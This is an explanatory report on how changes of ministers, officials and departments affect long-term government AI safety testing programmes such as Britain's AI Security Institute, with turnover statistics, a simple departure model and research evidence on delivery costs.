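# Ministerial Turnover and the Continuity of Long-Term AI Safety Policy

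## Why changes of minister matter for AI safety programmes

Ministerial turnover, also called churn, is the rate at which a government replaces the politicians in charge of a policy. It affects every field of government. *Ministerial appointments, resignations, reshuffles*, a tracker from the London think tank the Institute for Government, links fast turnover to damage in housing and further education.

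AI safety programmes are the teams and budgets governments use to test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and fund research on controlling them. Examples are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Their work builds up over years, but British cabinet ministers since 1997 have held a post for less than two years on average, according to the Institute for Government's *Government reshuffles*.

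A minister's short tenure does no harm if the successor continues the work, and it may help if the work was poor. How much a change of minister matters depends on the kind of change and on which decisions were waiting for the minister at the time.

### Who decides what

In Britain the prime minister decides which minister is responsible for what. Under the *Ministerial Code*, the prime minister must approve in writing any transfer of functions between departments, and any non-trivial transfer between junior ministers in the same department. The minister in charge of a department answers to Parliament for it and may delegate part of the work to a junior minister. For an AI testing programme, the minister decides whether it should exist, what it is for and roughly how much of the department's money it gets.

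Senior officials are civil servants, who normally stay when the government changes. The most senior, the permanent secretary, runs the department, advises the minister and answers personally to a parliamentary committee for the department's spending. A permanent secretary who thinks that a plan breaks the spending rules or wastes money puts the objection in writing and asks the minister for a written instruction. The permanent secretary must then carry out the instruction, and the papers go to the head of the public spending watchdog. This gives a small programme limited protection from closure, because the procedure is meant to catch improper or wasteful spending, and closing a small programme usually saves money.

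The programme head decides which model to test next, whom to hire and what to publish. The British government's formal title for this role is senior responsible owner, and its guidance makes that person accountable for results "within the policies set by ministers". Some heads have more influence than the title suggests. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day.

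### Four kinds of change

The mildest change is a new minister in the same government. The prime minister, the party's promises and the agreed budget stay the same, and collective responsibility still requires every minister to support what the government has jointly decided. A new minister can change priorities, tone and speed, but cannot alone reverse an agreed policy or move a unit to another department. The most common effect is probably delay, since the new minister has to learn the subject and get to know the people involved, who for AI testing include the heads of a few foreign companies. Ministers are often replaced for reasons unrelated to the policy, as in Tony Blair's wide reshuffle of May 2006, which followed bad local election results.

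A new prime minister from the same party can do far more, even without an election. In July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer, a fellow Labour politician, and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI. He kept Kanishka Narayan, who had covered AISI in a more junior post under Starmer, as AI minister and promoted him to cabinet level, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). A count of changes of AI minister would therefore show no change that month, although AISI had lost its department.

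When an election brings another party to power, all the ministers change at once, and the new ones may have promised voters the opposite of what the programme does. Officials are meant to provide continuity, but many of them move too. Nine of 16 departments changed their top official within six months of the 2010 election, and the Institute for Government's *Permanent secretaries* records 13 such changes between the 2024 election and January 2026.

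Even so, a change of party need not end a programme. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded AISI, and the Labour prime minister gave him credit for it in a session transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, by the MP Byrne (2026). The United States programme also continued, but with a different job. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their testing agreements with the government's centre to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan.

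Governments also reorganise departments, in what British officials call a machinery of government change. This can accompany a new minister, prime minister or governing party, or happen without any of them. It changes the chain of people above the programme, its budget holder and often its IT and pay arrangements. The UK government's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, announced in a single sentence that AISI was moving to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

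In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an opinion piece written within days of the reorganisation, Heloise Dunlop objected that the AI minister's responsibilities now straddle two departments, and that the three-year-old DSIT had only just recovered from the upheaval of its own creation. The National Audit Office has found that earlier reorganisations took longer and cost more than governments expected. Departments seldom track the benefits, so it is hard to tell whether any particular reorganisation was worthwhile. On 30 November, four months after the announcement, AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

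### The parts that take years

A minister can end something by deciding to, or let it end by not deciding, as when a contract runs out or a vacancy stays open. There are also things a minister cannot end in either way. The six main parts of a long-term AI safety programme differ considerably in whether and how a minister can end them.

| Part of the programme | What a new minister can stop by a decision | What ends through neglect | What the minister cannot stop |
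|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | The whole unit, new hiring, special pay | Posts that fall vacant, fixed-term contracts | Former staff using their skills elsewhere |
| Testing methods | A line of tests | An unbroken series of measurements | Use of tools and results already public |
| Model access | The government's side of the arrangement | Working contact with the companies | A company's own decision to share or withhold |
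| Research grants | Future rounds | The next round, if nobody opens it | Research already finished and published |
| Legislation | A bill that Parliament has not passed | A bill that runs out of time; unused powers in an Act | An Act in force, short of repeal by Parliament |
| International agreements | Support for a non-binding declaration | Influence in meetings that nobody attends | Treaty duties, until the country formally withdraws |

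Neglect probably damages staffing first. People who can test the most advanced models can also work at the companies that build them, so a few months of doubt about contracts may be enough to lose them. There is some evidence from a larger upheaval. When the Foreign Office merged with the international development department, turnover among staff at Grade 6, a senior rank below the top management, nearly doubled, according to Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach*.

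Interruptions weaken testing programmes. One of AISI's main findings, which Narayan (2026) reported to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*, is that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete doubled every five months from late 2024. Detecting such a trend requires comparable tests on each new generation of models. At that pace, a programme that stopped measuring for a year would miss a rise of slightly more than fivefold (2 to the power 12/5), and the newest models were already well ahead of the trend. A later team could test current models but might not be able to test the ones it missed, because companies withdraw old versions. Published tools are less vulnerable to interruption because other groups can keep using them whatever a minister decides. AISI's testing platform, Inspect, is one such tool, and is open source according to the encyclopedia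 article *AI Security Institute*.

Model access, meaning a company's permission to test its system, often before release, differs from the others because a minister can lose it but cannot order it. British testing is voluntary, though eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan has not ruled out a law requiring it. The American agreements are also voluntary, and the companies can leave them at any time.

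In September 2026 Anthropic launched its model Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, although similar American organisations had it. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Foreign governments can also affect access. In June the United States temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. Days earlier, a White House order had provided for a voluntary preview of certain new models for the US government before any other partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

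No change of British minister caused any of this, but the repair took a lot of ministerial attention. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to keep early access for AISI, including a gathering that the King hosted in Scotland and talks at the United Nations. He could then report that AISI's scientists were testing the latest models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A minister one month into the job might have managed the same, but would first have had to find out whom to contact.

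Grants are easier to interrupt than to cancel. Universities plan around the next funding round, and a new minister who is still learning the brief can miss its date without opposing the research. When Burnham closed DSIT, the department was midway through reforming research funding. In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026), former ministerial adviser Ben Johnson predicted a period of "policy flux".

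A new minister can abandon a proposal more easily than a law. In October 2026 the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services, was still in the House of Lords, and Narayan was considering whether it should also cover the risk of losing control of AI systems. A new minister could have dropped that idea without telling anyone. Once a bill becomes an Act, ministers must obey it unless Parliament votes to change it. They can still neglect parts of many Acts, which depend on ministers to bring sections into force and write the detailed rules.

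International agreements also vary in how easily a later government can abandon them. Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. If the compact is a political declaration, a later government could stop acting on it with only some embarrassment. A treaty would be harder to abandon, because ministers' duty to obey the law includes treaty obligations.

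### Why ministers should be able to change course

Ministers are supposed to change policy, because voters choose a government partly so that it will stop doing what the last one did. A programme that no election could change would be accountable to nobody. Robert Armstrong, once Britain's most senior civil servant, said that officials have "no constitutional personality" apart from the government of the day, a phrase the Institute for Government quotes with approval. On this view, a permanent secretary who protects a favourite programme from a sceptical minister is doing the job badly.

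Turnover also brings energy and money. Four months after taking office, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). That sum covers testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so testing's share may be modest. The Institute for Government accepts that some reorganisations are necessary, though it is wary of hasty ones, because they can force new issues onto the agenda and shake up departments that perform badly.

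Some programmes should end. Under official guidance, programme heads should consider stopping a project once the reason for it has gone. A testing unit could reach that point if its tests no longer distinguished strong models from weak ones, or if a better arrangement became available. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access to models. A minister who merged a voluntary testing unit into such a regulator would strengthen the policy even while closing the programme.

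This is a good argument for letting ministers decide, and it applies to the second column of the table above. It applies much less to the third, because nobody votes for an unopened grant round or a year's gap in the measurements, and a minister may not know that either has happened. A programme's defenders have a stronger case when they ask for somebody to make the decision knowingly and explain it to Parliament than when they ask for the decision to go their way.

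### The example programme

The effects of turnover are easier to count in an invented example, a public AI testing programme that runs for ten years and employs 100 specialists. That is close to the size of AISI, which has "more than 100" by Narayan's account. The invented programme is a unit inside a department and has no law of its own, so the prime minister can move it and the minister can close it without a vote in Parliament.

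Three posts matter most, and one person holds each at a time. The minister answers for the programme in Parliament. The senior official oversees it within the department and advises the minister on its future. The programme head runs it. Real bodies are more complicated (AISI has two directors), but three posts are enough to show how departures combine.

A ten-year programme will normally span at least two general elections. If its ministers stay as long as the average cabinet minister has since 1997, it will have more than five of them. The official and the head will leave at different times, and at some point newcomers may hold all three posts at once, leaving nobody in the chain who remembers why the programme tests what it does.

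## Measuring how often ministers and senior officials change

Published averages for how long British secretaries of state, the ministers who head departments, stay in a post range from 15 to 28 months, depending on the years covered. Anyone planning a programme needs a figure for the posts that oversee it, and can calculate one from the names of past holders and their dates in office.

### Building the record

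A record of turnover should track who held each duty, because job titles are a poor guide. Baker and Nye note in *The IfG Ministers Database tells us a lot* that unofficial ministerial titles change often and are often poorly recorded. For an AI testing programme, the record should list the minister responsible for the programme at each date, the senior official who oversaw it, and the programme head.

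Measuring turnover requires the dates when each minister or official started and left a post. The Institute for Government's database has these dates for ministers since 1979. The government's database of senior civil servants is not public, so dates for officials will probably have to come from press notices and old organisation charts.

Turnover figures also depend on what counts as leaving. Huber and Martinez-Gallardo's *Replacing Cabinet Ministers* (2008), a study of 19 parliamentary democracies between 1945 and 1999, counted only ministers who left the cabinet altogether. It excluded the roughly 15% of departing ministers who had moved to another top post, because such a move is often a reward and the study was about how parties replace poor performers. That definition is wrong for measuring a programme's continuity, because the programme loses its minister whether the minister is sacked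 or promoted to the Treasury.

The measure also needs a rule for ministers who return to a post. *Whitehall Monitor 2026*, the Institute for Government's annual report on the civil service (Keenan, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026), calls Shabana Mahmood the tenth home secretary in ten years. That figure counts appointments. Only nine people held the job, because Suella Braverman held it twice, with Grant Shapps in between for six days. Counting appointments is better for assessing the effect on a programme, because each one brings another handover. It seems reasonable to leave out someone who held a post for only two days, such as Michelle Donelan as education secretary in 2022, if the omission is stated.

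Departmental reorganisations belong on a separate list, with the date and the old and new departments, because they can leave most ministers in place. After Burnham split up DSIT, nearly all the ministers in the new business and science department came from the two departments that went into it, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*. Mixing the two lists can also exaggerate staff turnover. The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* puts turnover at the health department at 51% in 2021/22, even without counting 6,500 people who moved when the government dissolved Public Health England. Many of them may have kept doing the same work for a new employer.

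### People still in post

Suppose five people have held a post over ten years. Four left after 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 2 years, and the fifth has held it for the past five years. The four completed stays average 1.25 years, which is too low because it leaves out the longest stay. Counting the fifth stay as if it had ended gives an average of 2 years, which is still too low because that person will serve longer.

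A better estimate of average tenure divides all the time served, including the current holder's, by the number of departures. Here that is 10 years divided by 4, or 2.5 years, twice the figure from completed stays alone. The estimate is rough because there are so few departures. Its standard error is about half the estimate, so the true mean could easily be 1.5 or 3.5 years. Leaving out current holders causes the most error in comparisons between recent and earlier ministers, because more of the recent ones are still in post.

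Another easy mistake is to confuse the time someone has served so far with the total time they spend in a post. *Moving on*, the Institute for Government's report on civil service turnover, originally said that senior officials stayed in post for less than two years on average. After advice from the Cabinet Office, the institute corrected this to "have been in post for less than two years". If every official stayed exactly four years and their start dates were evenly spread, those in post on any given day would have served only two years on average.

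### British ministers since 1979

The Institute for Government's database covers more than 3,500 ministerial appointments and 1,100 people since the 1979 election. Over that period, secretaries of state have spent a little over two years in a role on average. The Institute puts the average for cabinet ministers since 1997 at under two years.

The best-known sign that turnover has increased is a comparison of secretaries of state appointed before and after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The earlier group averaged two years and four months in post, and the later group one year and three months. Both figures appear in *What can think tanks learn from the IfG’s Ministers Database?* (2024), published by Smart Thinking, a website for British think tanks. Institute for Government staff wrote the article to launch their database, so the institute is the original publisher, and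 citing both organisations would count one calculation twice.

The article does not explain how it counted ministers who were still in post. It appeared in September 2024, two months after an election had ended every Conservative minister's stay, so the only unfinished stays were those of Labour's new secretaries of state. Leaving them out would hardly change the average, but counting their two months as completed stays would lower it noticeably. The average of fifteen months may therefore be somewhat too short, but it is consistent with the record of home secretaries, whose nine departures in ten years give a mean of about 13 months.

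Some posts change hands much more often than others, which an average across all posts does not show. Between 1997 and September 2024 Britain had 23 chief secretaries to the Treasury, the ministers who control departments' spending, and four of them lasted less than six months. It also had 25 junior housing ministers. If one person held each post at a time, the mean stay was about 15 months for chief secretaries and 14 for housing ministers. The Institute for Government has recommended that junior ministers serve a minimum of two years and secretaries of state a minimum of three.

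A pooled average also leans towards the posts that change fastest, because they contribute more appointments. If holders of one post stay four years and holders of another stay one, twelve years will produce three stays in the first post and twelve in the second. The average stay is then 1.6 years, which is wrong for both posts. British AI ministers were junior ministers until July 2026, so the housing record may be a better guide to them than the cabinet average. Even that record can change, as when Burnham kept the housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, in the post he had held since the 2024 election and invited him to attend cabinet.

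Turnover also varies by department. In the same July reshuffle, Burnham replaced every minister in the Northern Ireland Office but kept six of the seven at the Department for Work and Pensions.

### Other countries

The Guardian's *UK cabinet ministers serve an average of 2.1 years in office* (2024) ranks 17 rich democracies by ministers' average term between 1974 and 2023. Swiss ministers serve longest, followed by those of Luxembourg and Germany. Britain is 14th, ahead of only Australia, France and Italy.

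Countries also differ in when their ministers leave, which affects how well anyone can plan. Of the 2,477 ministerial departures that Huber and Martinez-Gallardo studied, about a third happened while a government was still in office, rather than when it ended through an election or a collapse. In Ireland the share was 11%, so a programme there could have anticipated most departures by judging when the government would end. The share was 62% in Austria and more than half in Britain, where it would have been higher still if the study had counted ministers who changed jobs within the cabinet.

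### Officials

The usual headline figure for officials is the turnover rate, the share of staff who leave in a year. In 2025-26 it was 6.9%, or 37,945 people, a five-year low (Markson 2026, *Civil Service Statistics*). The Cabinet Office, which compiles the rate, counts only people who leave the civil service altogether, so the rate excludes an official who moves from an AI post to the Treasury, even though the AI programme has lost that person.

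The Institute for Government counts moves between departments as well as departures from the civil service. In 2023/24, 7.5% of officials left and a record 5.2% changed department, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*. In 2024/25 the combined total fell to 8.9%, with moves between departments making up fewer than 2 percentage points. Keenan and colleagues link the earlier peak partly to the creation of three new departments in 2023, including DSIT, and suspect that recruitment freezes caused much of the fall. Neither year seems a safe basis for a forecast. Nobody publishes figures for moves within departments across the whole civil service.

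The figures for senior civil servants, the few thousand people at the top, are fuller. About 18% of them left or changed roles in 2024-25, according to the body that reviews their pay (Dunton, 2026, *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications*). This includes 10.2% who left the senior civil service, 3.9% who went to another department and 3.7% who took a new role in the same one. Turnover was much higher in digital and data roles, which are probably the closest match to an AI programme. In those roles, 13.9% left the civil service and 17.3% changed department. The combined rate of 31% a year implies an average stay of just over three years, or less if moves within the department are counted.

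The pay review body also publishes a median tenure, which rose from 2.1 to 2.3 years in 2023-24, according to Markson (2025), in *‘Regrettable losses’ in senior civil service jump to 83%*. This seems too low for the turnover rate. If 18% of people leave their roles each year, the mean stay should be about five and a half years and the median nearly four. Most likely, the published median measures time served so far, and rapid growth in the senior civil service has brought in many recent arrivals. Treating 2.3 years as the typical completed stay would therefore probably overestimate how often officials change.

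Only 11 of the 21 permanent secretaries, the most senior officials, in place at the 2024 election were in the same role a year later, by Markson's (2025) count. Seven had left government and three had changed jobs within it. This rate covers the year after an election, so projecting it forward would be a mistake.

### The example programme

Suppose the example programme's ministers and senior officials stay two years on average, and its programme heads stay three. Two years is close to the long-run cabinet average for ministers but rather pessimistic for senior officials, given the figures above. The three years for programme heads is a guess.

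The simplest model assumes that every office-holder has the same chance of leaving in any given year, however long they have served. The chance of staying for any period is the product of the chances of staying through each short interval within it. If the mean stay is *m* years, the chance that today's holder is still in post after *t* years is therefore e^(−*t*/*m*), where e is about 2.718. The expected number of changes over a programme lasting *T* years is *T*/*m*.

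If a minister stays two years on average, the post will change hands an average of five times in ten years, which means six ministers. The number of changes varies by chance and will fall between three and seven only about three times in four. The chance that the first minister is still in office after five years is e^(−2.5), or 8%.

| Mean stay | Expected changes in ten years | Still there after two years | Still there after five years |
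|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year 3 months (secretaries of state appointed since 2016) | 8 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 years (example minister and senior official) | 5 | 37% | 8% |
| 3 years (example programme head) | 3.3 | 51% | 19% |

Based on the same column, the minister and the official each have a 63% chance of leaving within two years, and the head has a 49% chance. If the three departures are independent, the chance that all three posts change hands within two years is 19%. The programme runs for ten years, or five two-year periods, and the chance that all three posts change hands within at least one of those periods is 66%.

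The result depends heavily on how long the official stays. If the official stays five and a half years, as the general turnover rate for senior civil servants implies, the 19% falls to 9%.

### Why reshuffles break the model

The multiplication is valid only if people leave independently of one another, and British ministers do not. In the first week of September 2025, 13 of the 27 ministers attending cabinet changed role or left. If they had moved independently, after an average of two years in post, about one would have moved every four weeks, and the chance of 13 moving in the same week would have been less than one in a billion billion.

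Departures also cause other departures. Keenan and colleagues recount that Starmer planned a small reset and at first moved only three ministers. Then his deputy, Angela Rayner, resigned over unpaid tax on a property, and he rebuilt most of his team. Every minister left the business department. Ten months later Burnham took over, and 82 ministers had new roles by the end of his first week.

Reshuffles do not move officials, but officials can change posts around the same time. By January 2026, five departments, including DSIT, had both a secretary of state appointed in September 2025 and a permanent secretary appointed since the 2024 election.

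A minister's chance of leaving also changes over time. Since 1979, prime ministers have held their first major reshuffle, one with at least five cabinet-level changes, an average of 407 days after taking office, according to an analysis on PoliticsHome, a Westminster news site. A minister appointed with a new prime minister is therefore fairly safe for a year, after which the risk of being moved rises sharply. Prime ministers also change often. The Institute for Government's *Brexit at 10* (2026) lists six since the 2016 vote, and Burnham has now become the seventh.

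In the same example, some departures could instead come from a single event, such as an election followed by a reorganisation, that empties all three posts at once every five years on average. If the mean stays are unchanged, the chance that all three posts change within two years rises from 19% to 36%, and the chance that nobody leaves in that time rises from 7% to 15%. The average number of changes is the same, but they are clustered, with longer gaps between them.

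A real programme can replace the invented rate of one such event every five years with a rate from its own history, using the record of names and dates to count how often two or three of the posts changed hands within a few months of each other. It can also list some future events. Britain, for example, must hold its next general election by August 2029, early in any ten-year programme that starts now.

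## Estimating what turnover costs in delivery

The example programme will have about five changes of minister in ten years, by the estimate above. Each could cause anything from a few weeks' delay to the loss of many staff, and published research narrows that range only a little. Few studies look at ministers directly, and the best evidence comes from research on mayors, vacant posts and road engineers.

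### How a change does harm

Bedasso (2023), in *Ministerial Turnover and Performance of World Bank Education Projects*, notes that governments sometimes appoint ministers with little experience of their field. Some decisions wait while a new minister learns the subject. Officials can keep existing work going, but they usually cannot start a new grant scheme or commit the government to a position in international talks.

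New ministers can also reverse what their predecessors did. Under President Obama, the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote a rule limiting carbon emissions from power plants. The Trump administration replaced it, the Biden administration tried to strengthen it, and in 2022 the Supreme Court struck it down. Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, say the episode could leave both parties thinking the agency performs badly.

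In some countries a new minister or mayor also brings in new staff, which can do more damage than the change of leader. British ministers have much less freedom to do this.

Finally, people who expect to leave soon avoid work that takes years. In the first half of 2021 Kathleen McGettigan, a career official, was acting head of the US government's personnel office. The office had a long-standing backlog of retirement claims, which its staff processed by hand. Automating the work would have needed the cooperation of hundreds of agencies, and McGettigan could not have stayed to see it through. Richardson and colleagues argue that the staff below a temporary head hold back too, because the next head may drop whatever they start, and that outside groups whose help the agency needs do the same.

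### The shortened horizon

A simple model shows how strong this last effect could be. Suppose a minister counts a benefit only if it arrives while he or she is still in office. A benefit *B* that arrives in year *t* is then worth *B* times the chance of still being in post, from the previous section, or *B* × e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the minister's mean stay in years.

If the mean stay is two years, a benefit in year five keeps e^(−2.5), or about 8%, of its value to a minister. New testing equipment that costs £1 million now would have to bring benefits worth £12 million in year five for the minister to think it worthwhile. If the mean stay were 15 months, the benefits would have to be worth £55 million.

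One of the model's faults is that it assumes ministers care about nothing that happens after they leave office, but they belong to parties that want to win again, and some of them care about AI safety. If ministers give a fifth of full weight to benefits that arrive after they leave, the 8% rises to 27%.

A minister who ignores distant benefits can be expected to ignore distant costs too. A programme that spends and delivers at a steady rate therefore looks as worthwhile to a minister who will leave soon as to one who will stay. The model predicts neglect only where the costs come early and the benefits late, as with training specialists or building a new set of tests. It also predicts some enthusiasm for promises that a later minister will have to pay for.

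Ministers also often get credit early. They can announce a ten-year programme and be praised for it the same day, which gives them a reason to start long programmes but not to maintain them.

Brazilian mayors who have just lost an election offer a partial test of the model, because they know they will leave within months. In *Turnover*, Toral (2024) compared places where the mayor narrowly lost with places where the mayor narrowly won. After a defeat, local governments dismissed temporary staff, and health services declined before the winner took office. That fits the model. But the defeated mayors' governments also hired more permanent civil servants, and mayors who cared only about their own time in office would have had little reason to fill jobs that would outlast them.

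Permanent staff may have caused part of the decline, regardless of the mayors' motives. In MIT's *In Brazil, a look at why health care declines around elections*, a local health secretary says of permanent staff after a defeat, "They don't accept orders from those who lost." The model is therefore better for identifying which kinds of work are at risk than for estimating how much of that work a programme will lose.

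### Close elections in Brazil

Voters are more likely to remove a government that is already running things badly, so comparing places that changed their leaders with places that did not is misleading. To avoid this problem, *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2018) studies mayoral elections that the ruling party narrowly won or lost. Luck largely decides such elections, so the two groups of municipalities should otherwise be alike.

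Municipalities run about two-thirds of Brazil's primary schools. Mayors have considerable influence over who works in these schools, and politicians choose about 60% of the headteachers. The researchers studied municipalities where the ruling party stood again, roughly 2,500 in the 2008 elections and 3,100 in 2012. They fitted one line to the results where that party had lost and another where it had won, then measured the gap between the lines at a vote margin of zero. This is a regression discontinuity design.

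They also checked whether the two groups were alike. Parties did not seem able to push themselves just over the winning threshold. Only one of 42 characteristics measured before the election differed at the threshold, which is no more than chance would produce.

Eleven months after the new mayors took office, pupils in their schools scored lower in Portuguese and mathematics, by 0.08 standard deviations in fourth grade and 0.05 in eighth grade. A fall of 0.08 standard deviations would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The researchers put the loss at about a third of the gain from some of the most successful education reforms.

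Under new mayors, the share of schools with a new headteacher also rose by 28 percentage points, and the share of teachers who were new to their school rose by 11 points. Where the same party stayed in power, 46% of teachers were new to their school over two years, so teacher turnover in Brazilian schools was already high.

The most useful part of the study for other policy areas is its comparison with local schools that the mayor did not run. In those schools, a change of mayor brought no clear rise in staff replacement, and fourth-grade scores moved by an insignificant 0.01. A local recession or crime wave would have affected both kinds of school, so it cannot explain the results. The difference between the two kinds of school is clear for fourth-graders, but the data on eighth-graders are too limited to show one.

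Money does not seem to be the explanation either, since municipal spending did not fall. The new headteachers had 1.8 years less experience on average, and fewer of the teachers had degrees, but by the researchers' estimate these differences account for only about 0.02 of the fall in scores. Much of the rest probably came from disruption, as headteachers in these schools reported fewer staff meetings, less training, and textbooks that were late or wrong. But mayors also control school administrators and some of the money, so the study does not prove that replacing staff caused the whole effect. It is also unclear how long the harm lasts, because the estimates for three and five years later are still negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

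The published version, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), adds that new mayors' parties replaced staff across several services, among managers and ordinary employees alike.

Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, repeated the analysis and reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation. The results generally held when he changed the method. He also applied the design to Chile and found no effect on test scores. He concluded overall that political turnover has "weakly negative effects" on services. Akhtari and colleagues also cite a study of American cities in which a change in the mayor's party made no difference to crime rates. These null results would make sense if Chilean and American mayors replace fewer staff, but Brazil may also be unusual in other ways.

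### Ministers, vacant posts and project managers

Bedasso's study comes closest to addressing ministerial turnover. He compared the final ratings of 407 World Bank education projects that ended between 2000 and 2017 with the number of education ministers who served during each project. With controls for project length, design quality and changes of national leader, each additional minister was associated with a 3.4 percentage point lower chance of a "satisfactory" rating, the best of his four grades. The same analysis of 392 health projects found no significant link.

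Bedasso suggests that health ministers may more often have relevant expertise, or that health projects may depend less on the minister. He did not test either idea. His results are correlations, and a political crisis could cause both a change of minister and a failing project.

He also read the evaluation reports on 23 projects, chosen for having had very many or very few ministers. Evaluators mentioned turnover as a problem in six, all of which were rated poorly. Four of those six had material delays, compared with two of seven other projects with many ministers. The numbers for replaced managers were the same. He expected new ministers to slow projects by rewriting them, but found no obvious link, since most revisions fixed problems that supervisors had spotted. Ratings fell much less with each extra minister where the World Bank supervised the project well.

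Vacancies offer some evidence of how agencies perform without a permanent leader. In 2020, Richardson and colleagues asked senior US officials to rate the performance of agencies they knew. They compared the ratings with how long each agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since January 2017, which averaged 18 of a possible 42 months. Each additional year without one was associated with a rating about 0.15 lower, on a scale that ran from about −2 to 1.4. Only 9% of the officials approached completed the survey, but Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed on which agencies did well.

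On the researchers' fitted curve, the first year of a vacancy lowered an agency's rating by about 0.3 and the third by less than 0.1. One explanation is that once it is clear no permanent head is coming, the acting head can begin longer-term work and outside groups can take that person seriously.

An earlier study, Piper and Lewis (2022), is harder to reconcile with this. It found that agencies whose top posts had been vacant for three or four years had ratings about one standard deviation below those with steady confirmed leadership. Neither study establishes causation, since presidents may be slow to fill posts in agencies that already have problems.

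The best evidence on turnover among the people who run projects comes from California's transport department, which employs about 7,000 engineers in 12 districts. *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025) examines what happened to highway projects when more engineers than usual retired. Retirement depends mostly on age and pension rules, so it is less likely than a resignation to be a reaction to a failing project.

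When an extra 1% of a district's engineers retired, which is about six people in an average district, the mean cost of the projects begun that year rose by 4.3%. The projects also took 11.7 days longer, on top of an average of about a year. The effect on the median project's cost was about half as large and not statistically significant, so a few expensive projects may account for much of the rise.

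### What the British cases show

The Institute for Government's *All Change* counts 28 major pieces of legislation on further education (colleges and job training) over three decades, under 48 secretaries of state. It also counts three industrial strategies in one decade. According to the report, this constant reinvention caused waste and confused students and employers, who could not be sure that a qualification would still exist a few years later.

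The count of 48 probably includes several departments that shared responsibility for colleges, since a single post with an average stay of two years would have had about 15 holders in 30 years. The institute also chose further education, regional government and industrial policy because they had been in near-constant upheaval, so these cases show how bad things can get but not how often that happens. The totals also don't show whether a new minister usually brought a new law, or whether the new laws were worse than the ones they replaced.

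Universal Credit, the payment that merged several British welfare benefits, had five project directors in three years. Tom Sasse, who wrote *Moving on*, said it was "no surprise" that the project had so many problems, according to Public Finance's *High turnover of civil servants ‘costing government up to £74m a year’* (2019). The turnover very likely did harm, but trouble in a project is also a common reason to replace its director, so this one case cannot show how much of the trouble came first.

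The £74 million in that headline is the Institute for Government's upper estimate of what excessive turnover costs each year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That is roughly £135 per person in a civil service of today's size, about 550,000 people. The institute says the indirect costs are higher, citing a Treasury welfare team that changed almost completely in three years, but does not estimate them. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how turnover affects any particular programme. It also measures moves by officials, which the institute attributes to an open internal job market and limits on pay rather than to ministers.

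Failing departments also lose ministers, which weakens all three cases as evidence. The Brazilian design was meant to remove this problem. *The Impact of Individual and Collective Performance on Ministerial Tenure* (Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding, 2009) studies British ministers from 1945 to 1997. It assumes that prime ministers judge ministers partly by performance, and uses calls for a minister's resignation as a measure of that performance. If prime ministers do judge ministers this way, bad results and short stays will appear together even if short stays do no harm.

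### What a reorganisation costs

*All Change* estimates that creating a new department costs £15 million in the first year, and that the longer-term cost of the disruption is substantially higher. The £15 million is for a whole department, so moving one small unit should cost far less in cash.

The effect on the work itself may matter more. *Government fragmentation and educational outcomes* compares 11 municipalities that Chile split from existing ones between 1994 and 2004 with areas that tried to break away and failed. Mathematics scores in the new municipalities' elementary schools fell by 0.2 standard deviations, more than twice the Brazilian effect, and many teachers and school managers left. Schools that stayed with the original municipality suffered no measurable harm.

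AISI's move to the Cabinet Office was less disruptive than the Chilean schools' move to a newly created employer, because the Cabinet Office already had working systems for pay, hiring and IT. Bedasso's results also suggest that a single upheaval may do less harm than a lasting division of responsibility. Projects did worse where more ministries shared responsibility for education, but he found no significant link between splitting a ministry during a project and the project's rating.

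### When a change helps

Prime ministers cannot know in advance who will be good at the job. Huber and Martinez-Gallardo argue that some turnover corrects mistaken appointments, and that a government that finds it hard to dismiss ministers will keep more bad ones. On this view, whether turnover helps or harms depends on its cause. But they tested how long ministers last, not whether departments improved after a dismissal.

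The evidence on changes of whole governments is better. In *Electoral Turnovers*, Marx, Pons and Rollet applied the close-election method to presidential and parliamentary elections since 1945. Countries that narrowly elected a challenger did better afterwards than those that narrowly kept the incumbent, on a combination of measures that included the economy, trade, human development and peace. This may be because new leaders try harder to build a reputation.

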